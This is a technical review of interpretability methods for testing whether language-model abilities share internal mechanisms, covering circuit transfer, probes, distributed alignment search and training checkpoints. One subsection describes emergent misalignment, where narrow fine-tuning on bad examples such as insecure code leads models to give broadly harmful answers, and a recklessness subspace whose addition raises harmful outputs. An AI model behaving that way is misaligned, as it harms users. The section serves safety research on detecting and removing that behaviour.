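To decide whether a shortfall was real, they repeatedly drew random samples from the test prompts and measured how much a circuit's faithfulness varied on its own version. They counted transfer as failed if the shortfall exceeded nearly all of this variation. They compared 136 pairs across three models.

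| Task | Both directions succeed | One direction succeeds | Neither succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding numbers | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Saying who receives an object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Saying which object is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. One of the largest drops in faithfulness came from changing only which item the question asked about. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first of eight objects in boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

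In the same model, the circuit for saying who receives an object recovered 0.47 of the performance on a two-object version of the box task. A circuit for a different task can therefore do better than a circuit for another version of the same task. Someone who saw only the 0.27 score might conclude that the network has two separate abilities, even though the two sets of prompts differ only in the position of the answer.

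A low score between tasks needs to be compared with a within-task baseline. Suppose the circuit for A recovers 0.10 of the performance on B. If the circuits for two versions of A recover 0.85 of the performance on each other's version, and the same holds for B, then 0.10 is good evidence that the tasks need different circuits. If the circuits for two versions of A recover only 0.15, then 0.10 is almost no evidence of a difference between A and B. The baseline has to use the same model, circuit size and search method, because all of these affect the scores.

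The earlier studies contain parts of such a baseline. Kisako and colleagues tested two versions of one task, calculations in numerals and in words, and their circuits transferred well. Rai and colleagues found that circuits transferred in at least one direction between every pair of addition tasks. The arithmetic side of the comparison with language is therefore fairly secure, but the linguistic side has no equivalent check. The closest result in Hanna and colleagues' experiment is the IoU of 0.43 between naming capitals and naming countries, which covers only one kind of task.

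But the count of 43 out of 136 probably overstates the problem. The variation used as a threshold was typically about 0.06, so a circuit that scored 0.85 where the other version's own circuit scored 0.95 would usually count as a failure, even though it recovered most of the performance. The box task also accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. The team measured only how much scores vary between samples of test prompts. A second search on new prompts from the same version might find a somewhat different circuit, so some failures may come from the search. Running the search twice on each version would show how many of the failures do.

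Overlap is more useful for telling different tasks apart. Rai and colleagues found a median IoU of 0.54 for pairs of versions that transferred in both directions and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Both are far above the 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found between tasks, though part of this gap comes from the method, since Rai and colleagues' circuits were larger and all the same size. The small difference between 0.54 and 0.45 makes IoU a poor guide to whether one circuit can do another's work.

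### High scores can mislead too

A circuit that does well on two tasks may contain a separate mechanism for each. Rai and colleagues showed this by searching for a single circuit on an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in a box. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits in Llama-3.1-8B, each containing 5% of the model's connections.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Adding numbers | Objects in boxes |
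|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Objects in boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture did both tasks well, although neither task's own circuit could do the other task. About 28% of its connections appeared in both of those circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for boxes and 2% in neither. It therefore mostly combined two different circuits. This did not happen with every mixture. When the team repeated this mixture without integrated gradients, the circuit recovered 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes.

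The circuit for a single task can also combine several mechanisms if different examples require different ones, and one of those mechanisms may happen to work for another task. This is more likely with large circuits, which were among the best performers on other tasks in Hanna and colleagues' experiment. A researcher can check whether a circuit combines mechanisms by grouping examples that rely on similar connections and finding a circuit for each group. Rai and colleagues' automatic method for doing this separated different tasks completely, but within a task it worked reliably only for the versions that differed most.

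Even when both tasks need the same connection, they may read different directions in it, as in wiring 2 of the two-unit network.

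## Carrying an internal direction from one task to another

Researchers can test whether two tasks use the same direction by taking the direction that carries a variable in task A and applying it to task B. They can use it to read the variable while the network performs task B, or they can change the network's activity along it and see whether the answer to task B changes. This test is more precise than comparing circuits, which cannot show whether the direction is shared.

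### Reading a variable in a new task

A linear probe is a simple decoder that adds up a layer's activations with fixed weights and compares the sum with a threshold. Suppose a network represents whether a noun is plural both when it chooses a verb ("is" or "are") and when it chooses a pronoun ("it" or "they"). A researcher trains a probe to detect plural nouns during the verb task, then uses the same weights and threshold during the pronoun task. For comparison, the researcher also trains a probe on the pronoun task itself:

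Cross-task generalisation = (accuracy of A's probe on B − 50%) / (accuracy of B's own probe on B − 50%)

If A's probe is 80% accurate on B and B's own probe is 90% accurate, the result is 0.75. In 2020, the neuroscientist Silvia Bernardi and colleagues applied this kind of test to recordings from monkeys' brains and called it cross-condition generalisation.

The probe must be trained without any examples from task B. Suppose unit 1 carries the noun's number in task A, unit 2 carries it in task B, and the other unit stays at zero. A probe trained on both tasks can add the two units and get every example right, even though the tasks share no direction. A probe trained only on A relies on unit 1, which is always zero in B, so it does no better than guessing there. If B used A's direction with the sign reversed, the probe trained on A would get nearly every example in B wrong, so a score far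 below chance also suggests a shared direction.

A probe trained on task A can score poorly on task B just because its threshold is wrong. If the activity along a direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural nouns in A, but 4 and 6 in B, a threshold of 0 labels every noun in B as plural. The probe is then right half the time, even though the direction separates the nouns perfectly. Refitting only the threshold on B fixes this. A good score can also mislead if every plural noun in both tasks ends in "s", because the probe may be detecting the ending instead of the number. The test should therefore include words such as "mice".

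### Information that the network does not use

Even a probe that works perfectly on both tasks does not show that the network uses the direction. Suppose a layer has two units with activations h₁ and h₂, and the later layers depend only on h₁ + h₂. A probe can easily read a variable stored in h₁ − h₂, but changing that difference while keeping the sum fixed has no effect on the output.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) reports a gap of this kind in BERT, a family of transformers that fill in a hidden word. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb should be "is", because it is outside the relative clause "the officers love" and its subject is "skater". A model that wrongly placed the verb inside the clause should be more likely to choose "are".

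The team trained a probe to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They removed the probe's direction from the activity, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until they had eight directions at right angles to one another. They then changed the activity for the missing verb so that all eight probes classified it as inside the clause, by reversing the sign of the activity along some directions and multiplying its size by four along all eight.

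In the 12-layer model, probes were accurate at every layer, but only changes in layers 5 to 8 had the predicted effect. The probability of the wrong verb was about 8% before the change and rose by up to 14 percentage points. The opposite change, which placed the verb more firmly outside the clause, lowered the probability by at most 2 points, but the model had little room to improve. On sentences it had originally got wrong, the reduction was as large as 16 points. Changes along eight random directions had no systematic effect.

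Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the directions from one type of relative clause on another, for example from "that the employee welcomed" on "welcomed by the employee". The changes had the same kind of effect, but smaller, so the team concluded that the model's representation of clause boundaries is partly shared across types and partly specific to each.

This is better evidence of sharing than the priming experiment by Prasad and colleagues, which used the same sentence templates. Models in that experiment could have relied on the word "and" in the comparison sentences. In this experiment, the probes also had to distinguish words inside the clause from words outside it within a single sentence, where "and" doesn't help. The team used only past-tense verbs in the probes' training sentences, so the directions were unlikely to carry information about singular and plural verbs.

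The lack of effect in the early and late layers is less conclusive, because later nonlinear layers may respond to the altered activity in ways that linear probes cannot predict.

A small experiment across different models found the same gap between reading information from activations and using them to change a model's output. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained networks to convert one language model's activations into another's. For three pairs of models, the right question out of 20 could be identified from the converted activations in 45% to 50% of cases. But inserting them into the receiving model detectably influenced its text for only one pair, in 7 of 30 trials.

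### Learning a direction by intervening

An interchange intervention replaces part of the network's state on one input, the base, with the corresponding part from another input, the source. If the base is "The key" and the source is "The keys", replacing the part that encodes grammatical number should make the network choose a plural verb.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which direction to exchange. Let b be a layer's state on the base and s its state on the source, both written as lists of activations, and let a be a direction of length one. The new state is

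b + (s·a − b·a)a

Here s·a and b·a are the values of the source and the base along a. With a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (1, 0) and s = (0, 2), the base has a value of 0.6 along a and the source has 1.6. The difference is 1, so the new state is (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8). Its value along a is now 1.6, the same as the source's, while its value along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is still 0.8, the same as the base's.

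The network then continues from this state. During the search, its weights stay fixed and only the direction a changes, gradually, to make the source's answer more probable. Unlike a probe, which learns a direction that is easy to read, DAS learns one that changes the answer. To test for sharing, the researcher learns a on task A and applies it to task B without further training.

The studies below measure success with a log odds ratio:

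Effect = log [(P(base answer) / P(source answer)) before × (P(source answer) / P(base answer)) after]

Suppose the base answer is 30 times as probable as the source answer before the intervention, and the source answer is three times as probable as the base answer afterwards. With natural logarithms, the effect is log(30 × 3), or about 4.5. If the intervention changes nothing, the effect is log 1, which is 0.

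The effect can be large even when the network still gives the base answer. If the base answer starts out 1,000 times as probable as the other answer and is still ten times as probable afterwards, the effect is log(1,000/10), or 4.6, slightly more than in the first example.

### Seven filler-gap constructions

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used DAS to test whether a language model handles different filler-gap dependencies through the same direction. Sentences with these dependencies have a displaced phrase and an empty position, and Howitt and colleagues had used them in their training data experiments. The table shows the seven constructions and how often each occurs in a collection of 16,622 English sentences from the web.

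| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | 504 |
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | 308, including "wonder" |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked | (counted above) |
| Direct question | Who did the man like | Did the man like | 82 |
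| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | 6 |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked | 6 |

When a sentence has a filler, the verb needs no further object, so the next token can be a full stop or a word such as "was", but without a filler the verb needs an object such as "him". In Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, the team learned a separate direction for each layer at each position from the filler to the verb. For each position, they reported the largest effect in any layer. Two larger versions of the model gave similar results.

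The researchers first learned directions from six constructions together and tested them on the seventh. At every position in sentences with one clause, the effect on the unseen construction was significantly larger than on either of two control tasks. One control was subject-verb agreement, which also links words that are some distance apart. The other compared verbs that need an object with verbs that do not, as in "the man liked" and "the man ran", so its answers, "him" and a full stop, were the same as in several filler-gap constructions. If the direction had merely made a full stop more likely than "him", it should have worked on this control too.

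The team also varied whether the filler was animate ("who", "the boy") or inanimate ("what", "the chair"). Linguistic theories don't usually give animacy a role in the structure of these sentences. The table shows the average effects implied by the team's regression coefficients.

| Test sentences | At the filler | At "the" | At the noun | At the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar construction, same animacy | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 11.6 |
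| Familiar construction, different animacy | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| New construction, same animacy | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| New construction, different animacy | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 6.8 |

At the verb, switching to a new construction hardly reduced the effect, while changing the filler's animacy reduced it by more than a third. At the filler, switching to a new construction halved the effect, perhaps because constructions begin with different words ("who", "the boy") but all lead to a verb whose object is missing.

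Boguraev and colleagues compare the influence of animacy to the "lexical boost" in humans, where priming is stronger when sentences share words. At least part of the influence of animacy has a simpler explanation. In most of the constructions, changing the filler from "who" to "what" also changed the answer the network had to avoid, from "him" to "it". A direction that partly encodes an expected "him" would work less well on the inanimate sentences, especially at the verb, where the next token is the answer.

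### Sources and sinks

In a second experiment, the team learned each direction from a single construction and tested it on all the others. They call a construction a source if its directions work well on others, and a sink if directions from others work well on it. Rarer constructions tended to be stronger sinks. More frequent ones tended to be stronger sources, though this trend was weaker. Transfer was particularly strong into pseudo-clefts, one of the two rarest constructions.

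The researchers suggest that frequent constructions appear often enough for the model to develop robust mechanisms for them, which it then uses for rarer, similar constructions. But relative clauses are a weak source even though they are the most frequent construction, and topicalisation is a weak sink even though it is rare. The researchers attribute this to both being unlike the other constructions. For instance, only topicalisation begins with an ordinary phrase; the others begin with a question word or have no filler phrase of their own at that point.

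Transfer was stronger between constructions that shared features such as the type of filler. But with only seven constructions, frequency and similarity can explain almost any pattern if each is used to explain the exceptions to the other. The claim about frequency also concerns how the model learned, so testing it would require applying DAS to earlier checkpoints, not just the final model.

The weak transfer into topicalisation fits Howitt and colleagues' result that adding clefts to a network's training data did not teach it topicalisation. Their network was a much smaller LSTM, though, so the two results may have different causes.

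A final experiment tested whether directions from one-clause sentences also worked on longer ones, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked up to the first noun, before the two kinds of sentence differ. The effect dropped at "said", grew again over the following words, and was clearly above the controls at "liked". So a direction that carries the dependency at one point in a sentence may not carry it throughout.

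### New words and whole components

The sentences in these experiments came from templates, and a direction learned from a few hundred of them may depend on their particular words. Kumon and Yanaka (2026) tested this in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, using similar versions of the seven constructions. They learned DAS directions in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 200 sentence pairs per construction, then tested them on sentences with an entirely different vocabulary. The directions failed to generalise to these sentences, though they had worked on new sentences with familiar words.

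The test sentences with new words also used new templates, so the change in structure may have contributed to the failure. The result also doesn't rule out a shared direction, because DAS might find one if it were trained on more varied sentences. But the failure does weaken the evidence from the original experiment, in which the training and test sentences came from the same templates.

Kumon and Yanaka got more stable results from ordinary interchange interventions, which replace the whole output of an attention head or feed-forward layer. The pattern was much the same with familiar and unfamiliar words. In all seven constructions, the same few attention heads in the middle layers had the largest effects, so the researchers concluded that the model has a shared mechanism for filler-gap dependencies.

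The same method found no common pattern for "any" and "ever", which usually need a word such as "no" or "if" earlier in the sentence. The heads and layers with the largest effects differed across the eight constructions that allow these words, even though some linguistic theories treat these constructions as one phenomenon.

Replacing a component's whole output requires no training, so it cannot overfit, but it also replaces everything else the component carries. The team swapped outputs between two sentences of the same construction, then compared where the effects occurred across constructions. This shows that the constructions depend on the same heads, which is sharing in the loosest sense. DAS at least tests whether they depend on the same direction.

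This difference may explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. When Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the activations of the three most important heads by up to 1.5, the model improved on most of the filler-gap tests it hadn't already mastered. It also improved on subject-verb agreement across intervening phrases, which Boguraev and colleagues had used as an unrelated control. The heads may contribute to both abilities but carry the information for each along a different direction.

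### The same grammar in other languages

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues extended the method to 15 languages, including Russian, Farsi, Chinese and Korean, in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). They learned a direction in one language and tested it in the others, for three phenomena: subject-verb agreement, the gender of pronouns, and questions such as "I know what she saw". Not every language has all three. Chinese verbs, for example, do not agree in number with their subjects. The experiment used four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

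Directions from one language worked significantly better in other languages than in two controls. One control applied them to a different phenomenon, and the other kept the sentences but replaced the answers with unrelated, ungrammatical words, such as "dog" and "run" after "The man beside the car". For number agreement and questions, the team also used a control from Kumon and Yanaka, with grammatical answers that had not appeared in training. Transfer was still mostly higher than in the other controls, so the directions did more than make particular answers more likely.

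Transfer was stronger between languages with more similar grammar, for all three phenomena and at every position tested. Belonging to the same language family had a less consistent effect, and model size had no significant effect of its own.

The team argues that this pattern is evidence against a rival explanation, in which the directions match words with their translations and carry no grammatical information. But the team's own measurements show that languages with similar grammar also tend to share more related words and more tokens, so transfer based on vocabulary could produce much the same pattern. The transfer between languages with different scripts is better evidence against the rival explanation, because such languages have few tokens in common.

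Languages did not divide into sources and sinks. In the one model with public training data, languages whose directions worked well in other languages also tended to be ones where directions from other languages worked well. The correlations were 0.70 for number agreement, 0.89 for gender and 0.44 for questions. The researchers call such languages hubs and find that their grammar tends to be close to that of the other languages in the sample.

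The amount of training data in a language correlated weakly with that language being a hub for number agreement (0.23) and questions (0.20), but strongly for gender (0.72). These correlations come from just 7 to 13 languages, so the study cannot confidently separate the effect of grammar from that of training data.

### Misbehaviour in separately fine-tuned models

Researchers have also carried directions between networks that learned different tasks from the same starting point. The best-known case concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can also lead it to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction behind this behaviour, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes their work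 in detail.

Researchers fine-tuned copies of one model on different kinds of bad examples and calculated a direction for each copy from average differences in activity. In all but four layers, the cosine between any two of these directions was above 0.8, an angle of less than 37 degrees. They then removed one copy's direction, the unit vector a, from that copy's activity h by computing h − (h·a)a, which sets the value along a to zero. Harmful answers fell from 17% to 4% when they removed it in one layer, and to 0.25% when they removed it in every layer. Removing the same direction from two copies trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their harmful answers.

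This is strong evidence that the copies depend on similar directions, but the copies all started with the same weights. Each round of fine-tuning may have strengthened a direction already in the original model, or the shared weights may have made the same new direction easy to learn every time. Soligo and colleagues suggested that the direction was already relevant in the original model, but they calculated it from misbehaving models.

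Nadaf gave the original model the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, any differences in the model's activity must have come from the description. Nadaf extracted a four-dimensional subspace from these differences for each of four topics, including sport and code. When a vector from the shared subspace was added to the original model's activity, up to 45.4% of its answers were harmful. A random vector of the same size had no such effect.

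The recklessness subspaces for different topics had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical and random subspaces score 0.0008. Random subspaces are a very weak comparison, because any contrast that works similarly in every topic will produce a large overlap. When Nadaf extracted subspaces for writing style in the same way, they overlapped even more across topics, at 0.80. The overlap between the main subspaces for recklessness and style is more informative. It was 0.18, which means the two are largely distinct. These results come from a single model.

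### Directions that work for the wrong reason

DAS rewards any direction that changes the answer, including one the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1 is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. Unit 2 is always 0 in this task, but a positive value would make later layers produce a plural verb. So neither unit normally affects the choice of verb.

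In an example with a singular base, b = (−1, 0), and a plural source, s = (1, 0), the experiment exchanges the direction a = (1, 1)/√2. The source exceeds the base by √2 along a, so the new state is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). Unit 2 is now positive, so the network chooses a plural verb. The experiment appears to have found a direction for number, even though the inputs differ only in unit 1 and the change in the answer came from unit 2. If a makes an angle θ with the axis of unit 1, the exchange changes unit 2 by sin 2θ, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search for the most effective direction will therefore find this one.

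Replacing the whole layer is a useful check. It changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which does not affect the verb. If replacing one direction in a component changes the answer but replacing the whole component does not, the direction may work through such a dormant pathway.

Makelov and colleagues found an example in a language model whose task was to predict who receives an object. DAS found a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names in the sentence, although an earlier analysis had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions are common in feed-forward layers. These layers typically have about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so their activity can vary within a subspace of about three quarters of the dimensions without affecting the layer's output.

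The researchers acknowledge that the layer might instead contain two real representations of the variable whose effects cancel out. They consider this unlikely because it would have to be true of nearly every feed-forward layer between two parts of a circuit.

In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues, including some of DAS's developers, argue that this definition of an illusion is too broad and would reject plainly correct explanations. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and tested its directions. Both sides agree that DAS can find genuine representations. Makelov and colleagues found one for the same task in the residual stream, where they think illusions are less likely. This matters for the grammar experiments because both studies by Boguraev and colleagues also exchanged directions there.

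Successful transfer to a second task does not rule out a dormant pathway. If unit 1 also varies with number in task B, and changing unit 2 would also change task B's answer, the false direction will work on both tasks.

### Flexible maps and unnatural states

DAS with a single direction fits only one number per dimension of the layer. Some researchers have proposed allowing any nonlinear function of the layer's state, since networks may store variables in curved patterns. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly general assumptions, such a flexible map can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. Their maps also got perfect matching scores on language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

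Restricting the search to one direction makes overfitting much harder, though Kumon and Yanaka's results suggest that a direction can still overfit a narrow set of sentences. Testing the direction on another task gives some protection against this, because the search did not fit it to that task. The protection is weaker when both tasks use the same words and answers.

Another objection is that interventions may create states that never occur in normal operation. In the dormant pathway example, unit 2 takes a value of 1, although it was always 0 before. An interchange sets the chosen direction to a value that occurs on a real input, but that value may never occur together with the rest of the state. Multiplying activity by four, as Ravfogel and colleagues did, or adding a large vector, as Nadaf did, can move even the value along the chosen direction outside its normal range.

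If altering a network's internal state produces one unlike those on real inputs, the effect shows what the network can do, which may differ from what it normally does. Ravfogel and colleagues found similar trends with other multipliers, so their result does not depend on the exact size of the change. Researchers can also compare each altered state with the nearest states on real inputs and exclude altered states that are too far away.

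### Controls for a shared direction

When a direction works on two tasks, the main rival explanations are that it depends on particular vocabulary or that it changes answers in general. Testing it on held-out words, including held-out answers, checks the first, and testing it on an unrelated task checks the second. The unrelated task should use the same answers wherever possible, as the comparison of verbs with and without an object did. If the answers differ, the direction can have no effect on the unrelated task simply because it doesn't influence those words.

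Repeating the full procedure on an untrained network shows how much of the result comes from the method. Cárdenas Piepereit compared activations in two trained language models using a standard similarity index that runs from 0 to 1. In the middle layers, the index was about 0.01, compared with 0.8 for untrained versions of the same models. When measured only by the overlap between each example's nearest neighbours in the two models, similarity was higher after training, as expected. The first index alone would have seemed to give strong evidence that the untrained models shared a representation, even though they had learned nothing.

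For DAS, the equivalent control is to learn a direction in a network with random weights and test it on the second task. An untrained network gives arbitrary answers, so the researcher should measure how far the intervention shifts the probabilities of those answers, using the log odds ratio, as for the trained network. If the shift carries over to the second task as well as it does in the trained network, the trained network's transfer is no evidence that its abilities share a representation.

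## Following two abilities through training

Checkpoints saved during training provide a partial record of how a network's abilities developed, which tests on the finished network cannot show. Researchers measure abilities A and B at a series of checkpoints, along with a candidate mechanism, such as a set of attention heads or a direction in activation space. If both abilities developed through that mechanism, it should appear no later than either of them, and disabling it at an early checkpoint should harm both.

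Networks learn a lot in the first few percent of training, so researchers often choose checkpoints at roughly doubling intervals, such as steps 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. They also need a rule that turns each learning curve into a single date. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, find the two neighbouring checkpoints, t₁ and t₂, between which the score rises fastest relative to the logarithm of the step number, and calculate

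Date = √(t₁ × t₂)

If the steepest rise is between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the date is step 1,414, although the change could have happened anywhere in between.

### Why appearing together proves little

A more common rule is to use the first checkpoint where a score passes a threshold. Suppose ability A's score rises steadily from 0% at step 1,000 to 100% at step 9,000, while ability B's rises from 0% at step 4,000 to 100% at step 6,000.

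| Threshold | A passes at step | B passes at step | Apparent order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3,000 | 4,500 | A first |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | Together |
| 75% | 7,000 | 5,500 | B first |

The same two curves give all three possible orders, so a claim about timing should hold across a range of thresholds.

Abilities can also rise together because the whole network is improving, or fall together because something has disturbed it. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model gained extra layers during training. The early additions disrupted its scores for both induction heads and function-vector heads, and both recovered with further training. Researchers can check for a general cause by measuring several unrelated abilities at the same checkpoints. If A and B rise and fall together no more closely than they do with the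 unrelated abilities, their timing is not evidence that they share a representation.

A consistent order is only slightly better evidence. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) followed nine models from four families and found that skills emerged in a similar order across them, with composite tasks after the simpler tasks they combine. The composite tasks may build on the simpler ones, or they may just take longer to learn. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) found that transformers learning algebra first learned to copy, then learned to recognise identity elements and eliminate wrong answers together. The paper takes this as a sign that both later abilities build on copying. That is plausible, but two harder abilities with no connection to copying could produce the same training curves.

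The timing in a single training run may also be partly luck. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared three ways of starting training, with four random seeds for each. In one setting, only one network learned within 5,000 steps to say who receives an object. It had trained on cellular automata first, but so had three of the networks that did not learn this in that time.

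### Two transitions that may look like one

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) shows how much the choice of checkpoints matters. The study compares the development of induction heads with that of attention sinks, heads that put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. It covers three models with about a billion active parameters and up to ten checkpoints of each. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the correct earlier token at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions. The threshold for sinks is 30 times. The table shows how many billion tokens each model had been trained on at the first checkpoint that met each condition.

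| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| At least 10% of heads are sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| At least 50% of heads are sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |

In Pythia, induction heads and the first 10% of sinks seem to emerge together, but the previous checkpoint is at 1.1 billion tokens, so one could have formed long before the other. Xu acknowledges that these may be two transitions that more closely spaced checkpoints would separate. A calibration elsewhere in the study supports this caution, since at least one head had already passed the induction threshold at step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens), with a score of 125.

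In the other two models, Xu reports that sinks took 10 to 20 times as many training tokens to form as induction heads, using the 50% condition for sinks. Under the 10% condition, sinks in OLMoE took only twice as many. OLMoE's induction heads were already present at 20 billion tokens, the earliest checkpoint its developers published, so they may have formed much earlier. The separation is clearest in OLMo, where almost no heads were sinks at 52 billion tokens, well after the induction heads had formed.

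Xu also found that an ability can persist while the heads behind it change. In each model, the first and final sets of induction heads had an IoU of only about 0.3. These sets contain just a few heads, so one or two changes can alter the IoU a lot, but the ablations suggest that some of the turnover is real. In Pythia, disabling the heads that later dropped out of the set lowered accuracy on a copying test by 10.2 percentage points when they first formed, but did not lower it at the end of training, by which time they had become sinks.

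One head in OLMoE also lost its induction pattern, but it began attending to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which is a step in the same mechanism. Disabling it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large part of the model's final 4% to 5% on this test. A researcher who followed only the heads that passed the induction threshold would have wrongly concluded that this head had left the circuit. Each model comes from one training run, and its heads might develop differently in another.

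### A common origin for two kinds of head

Function-vector heads provide a more detailed case of components that change roles. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt studied how 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters learn a task from examples in the prompt. Such a prompt might list pairs of opposites, such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", and end with "fast". Function-vector heads carry a summary of the task that the examples show. The researchers identified them in three steps:

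1. Average each head's output over many prompts for the same task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1.

Function-vector score = P(correct answer) with the replacement − P(correct answer) without it

Yin and Steinhardt also gave each head an induction score, which measures how strongly the head shows the induction pattern on a repeated random sequence, as in the test for prefix-matching heads.

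They then compared the 2% of heads with the highest function-vector scores and the 2% with the highest induction scores. In seven of the models, no head was in both groups, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. Finding no overlap is not surprising by itself, because random groups of this size would share 2% of their heads on average, and in the smallest model each group is a single head. The two scores were still related. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads were about as high for function vectors.

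This relationship makes a simple ablation misleading. When the researchers disabled the heads with the highest induction scores, the models got worse at learning from examples, but some of those heads also had high function-vector scores. They therefore repeated the ablation, leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads intact when disabling induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads. Disabling the remaining function-vector heads still caused a large drop in performance.

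The result depends on the measure of learning from context. Earlier work used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, which shows how much a model benefits from having read more. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap was smaller in larger models. The two kinds of head therefore show a double dissociation between two abilities that researchers had both called in-context learning.

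### Precursor, mixture or spare part?

Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models, each trained for 143,000 steps, to see how the separation arose. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Their early induction scores were as high as those of specialised induction heads, but fell as their function-vector scores grew. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

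One of the two explanations they consider is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, and are gradually replaced because function-vector heads work better. Accuracy at learning from examples began to rise when induction heads appeared and kept rising afterwards, as we would expect if this were true. But this explanation does not account for function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

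The other explanation is that a function-vector head combines induction with another mechanism, and its induction score falls because its attention is now split between the two. Yin and Steinhardt object that disabling function-vector heads without high induction scores still seriously harms performance, which would be surprising if induction were essential. But they excluded only the top 2% of heads by induction score, which weakens the objection because many of the heads they disabled may still have done some induction.

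Timing also partly explains the one-way pattern. At step 1,000, there were hardly any function-vector heads that could have become induction heads, and by step 16,000, induction scores had stopped rising. Xu's results make it more plausible that training merely reused available heads, since induction heads in Pythia 1B also became attention sinks.

These findings fit a shared precursor that later split into two specialised mechanisms, but they don't prove that one existed. Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads only in finished models. Disabling the induction heads in a checkpoint from, say, step 4,000 would test whether both abilities depended on them at that stage. To test whether function-vector heads need induction heads to form, researchers would have to remove induction during training, which Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) comes close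 to this by suppressing copying throughout training.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function-vector heads into "writers" and "cancellers", so an average over the top 2% could mix heads that have different roles and developed differently during training.

### Probes can improve before the network does

Researchers often track a representation by training a new probe at every checkpoint. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) extends this to pairs of tasks by calculating the principal angles between the subspaces their probes use at successive checkpoints. A growing angle would suggest that the tasks' representations are separating.

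Wang and colleagues point out that this approach assumes changes in a probe's performance reflect what the network is acquiring, which nobody has independently validated. In Pythia-410M, a probe for whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest at around step 297, while the model's own choices between grammatical and ungrammatical verbs improved fastest at around step 1,414. The probe may have had an easier task, because the last word before the verb alone predicted the correct form 84.7% of the time. The probe did not clearly beat that figure until roughly step 1,000, so much of its early progress could have come from recognising single words.

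Information can also stay readable after it stops determining the output. Pythia-410M's next-word predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at step 256 and then moved away from them, but probes could read a word's frequency from the model's activity just as well afterwards.

As an alternative, the team measures whether training is currently acting on a concept. At each checkpoint, they calculate how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the network's activity, and what share of this sensitivity (in squared terms) lies in the subspace that the concept's probe reads. If the subspace has k of the layer's d dimensions,

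Engagement = log₂ [share / (k/d)]

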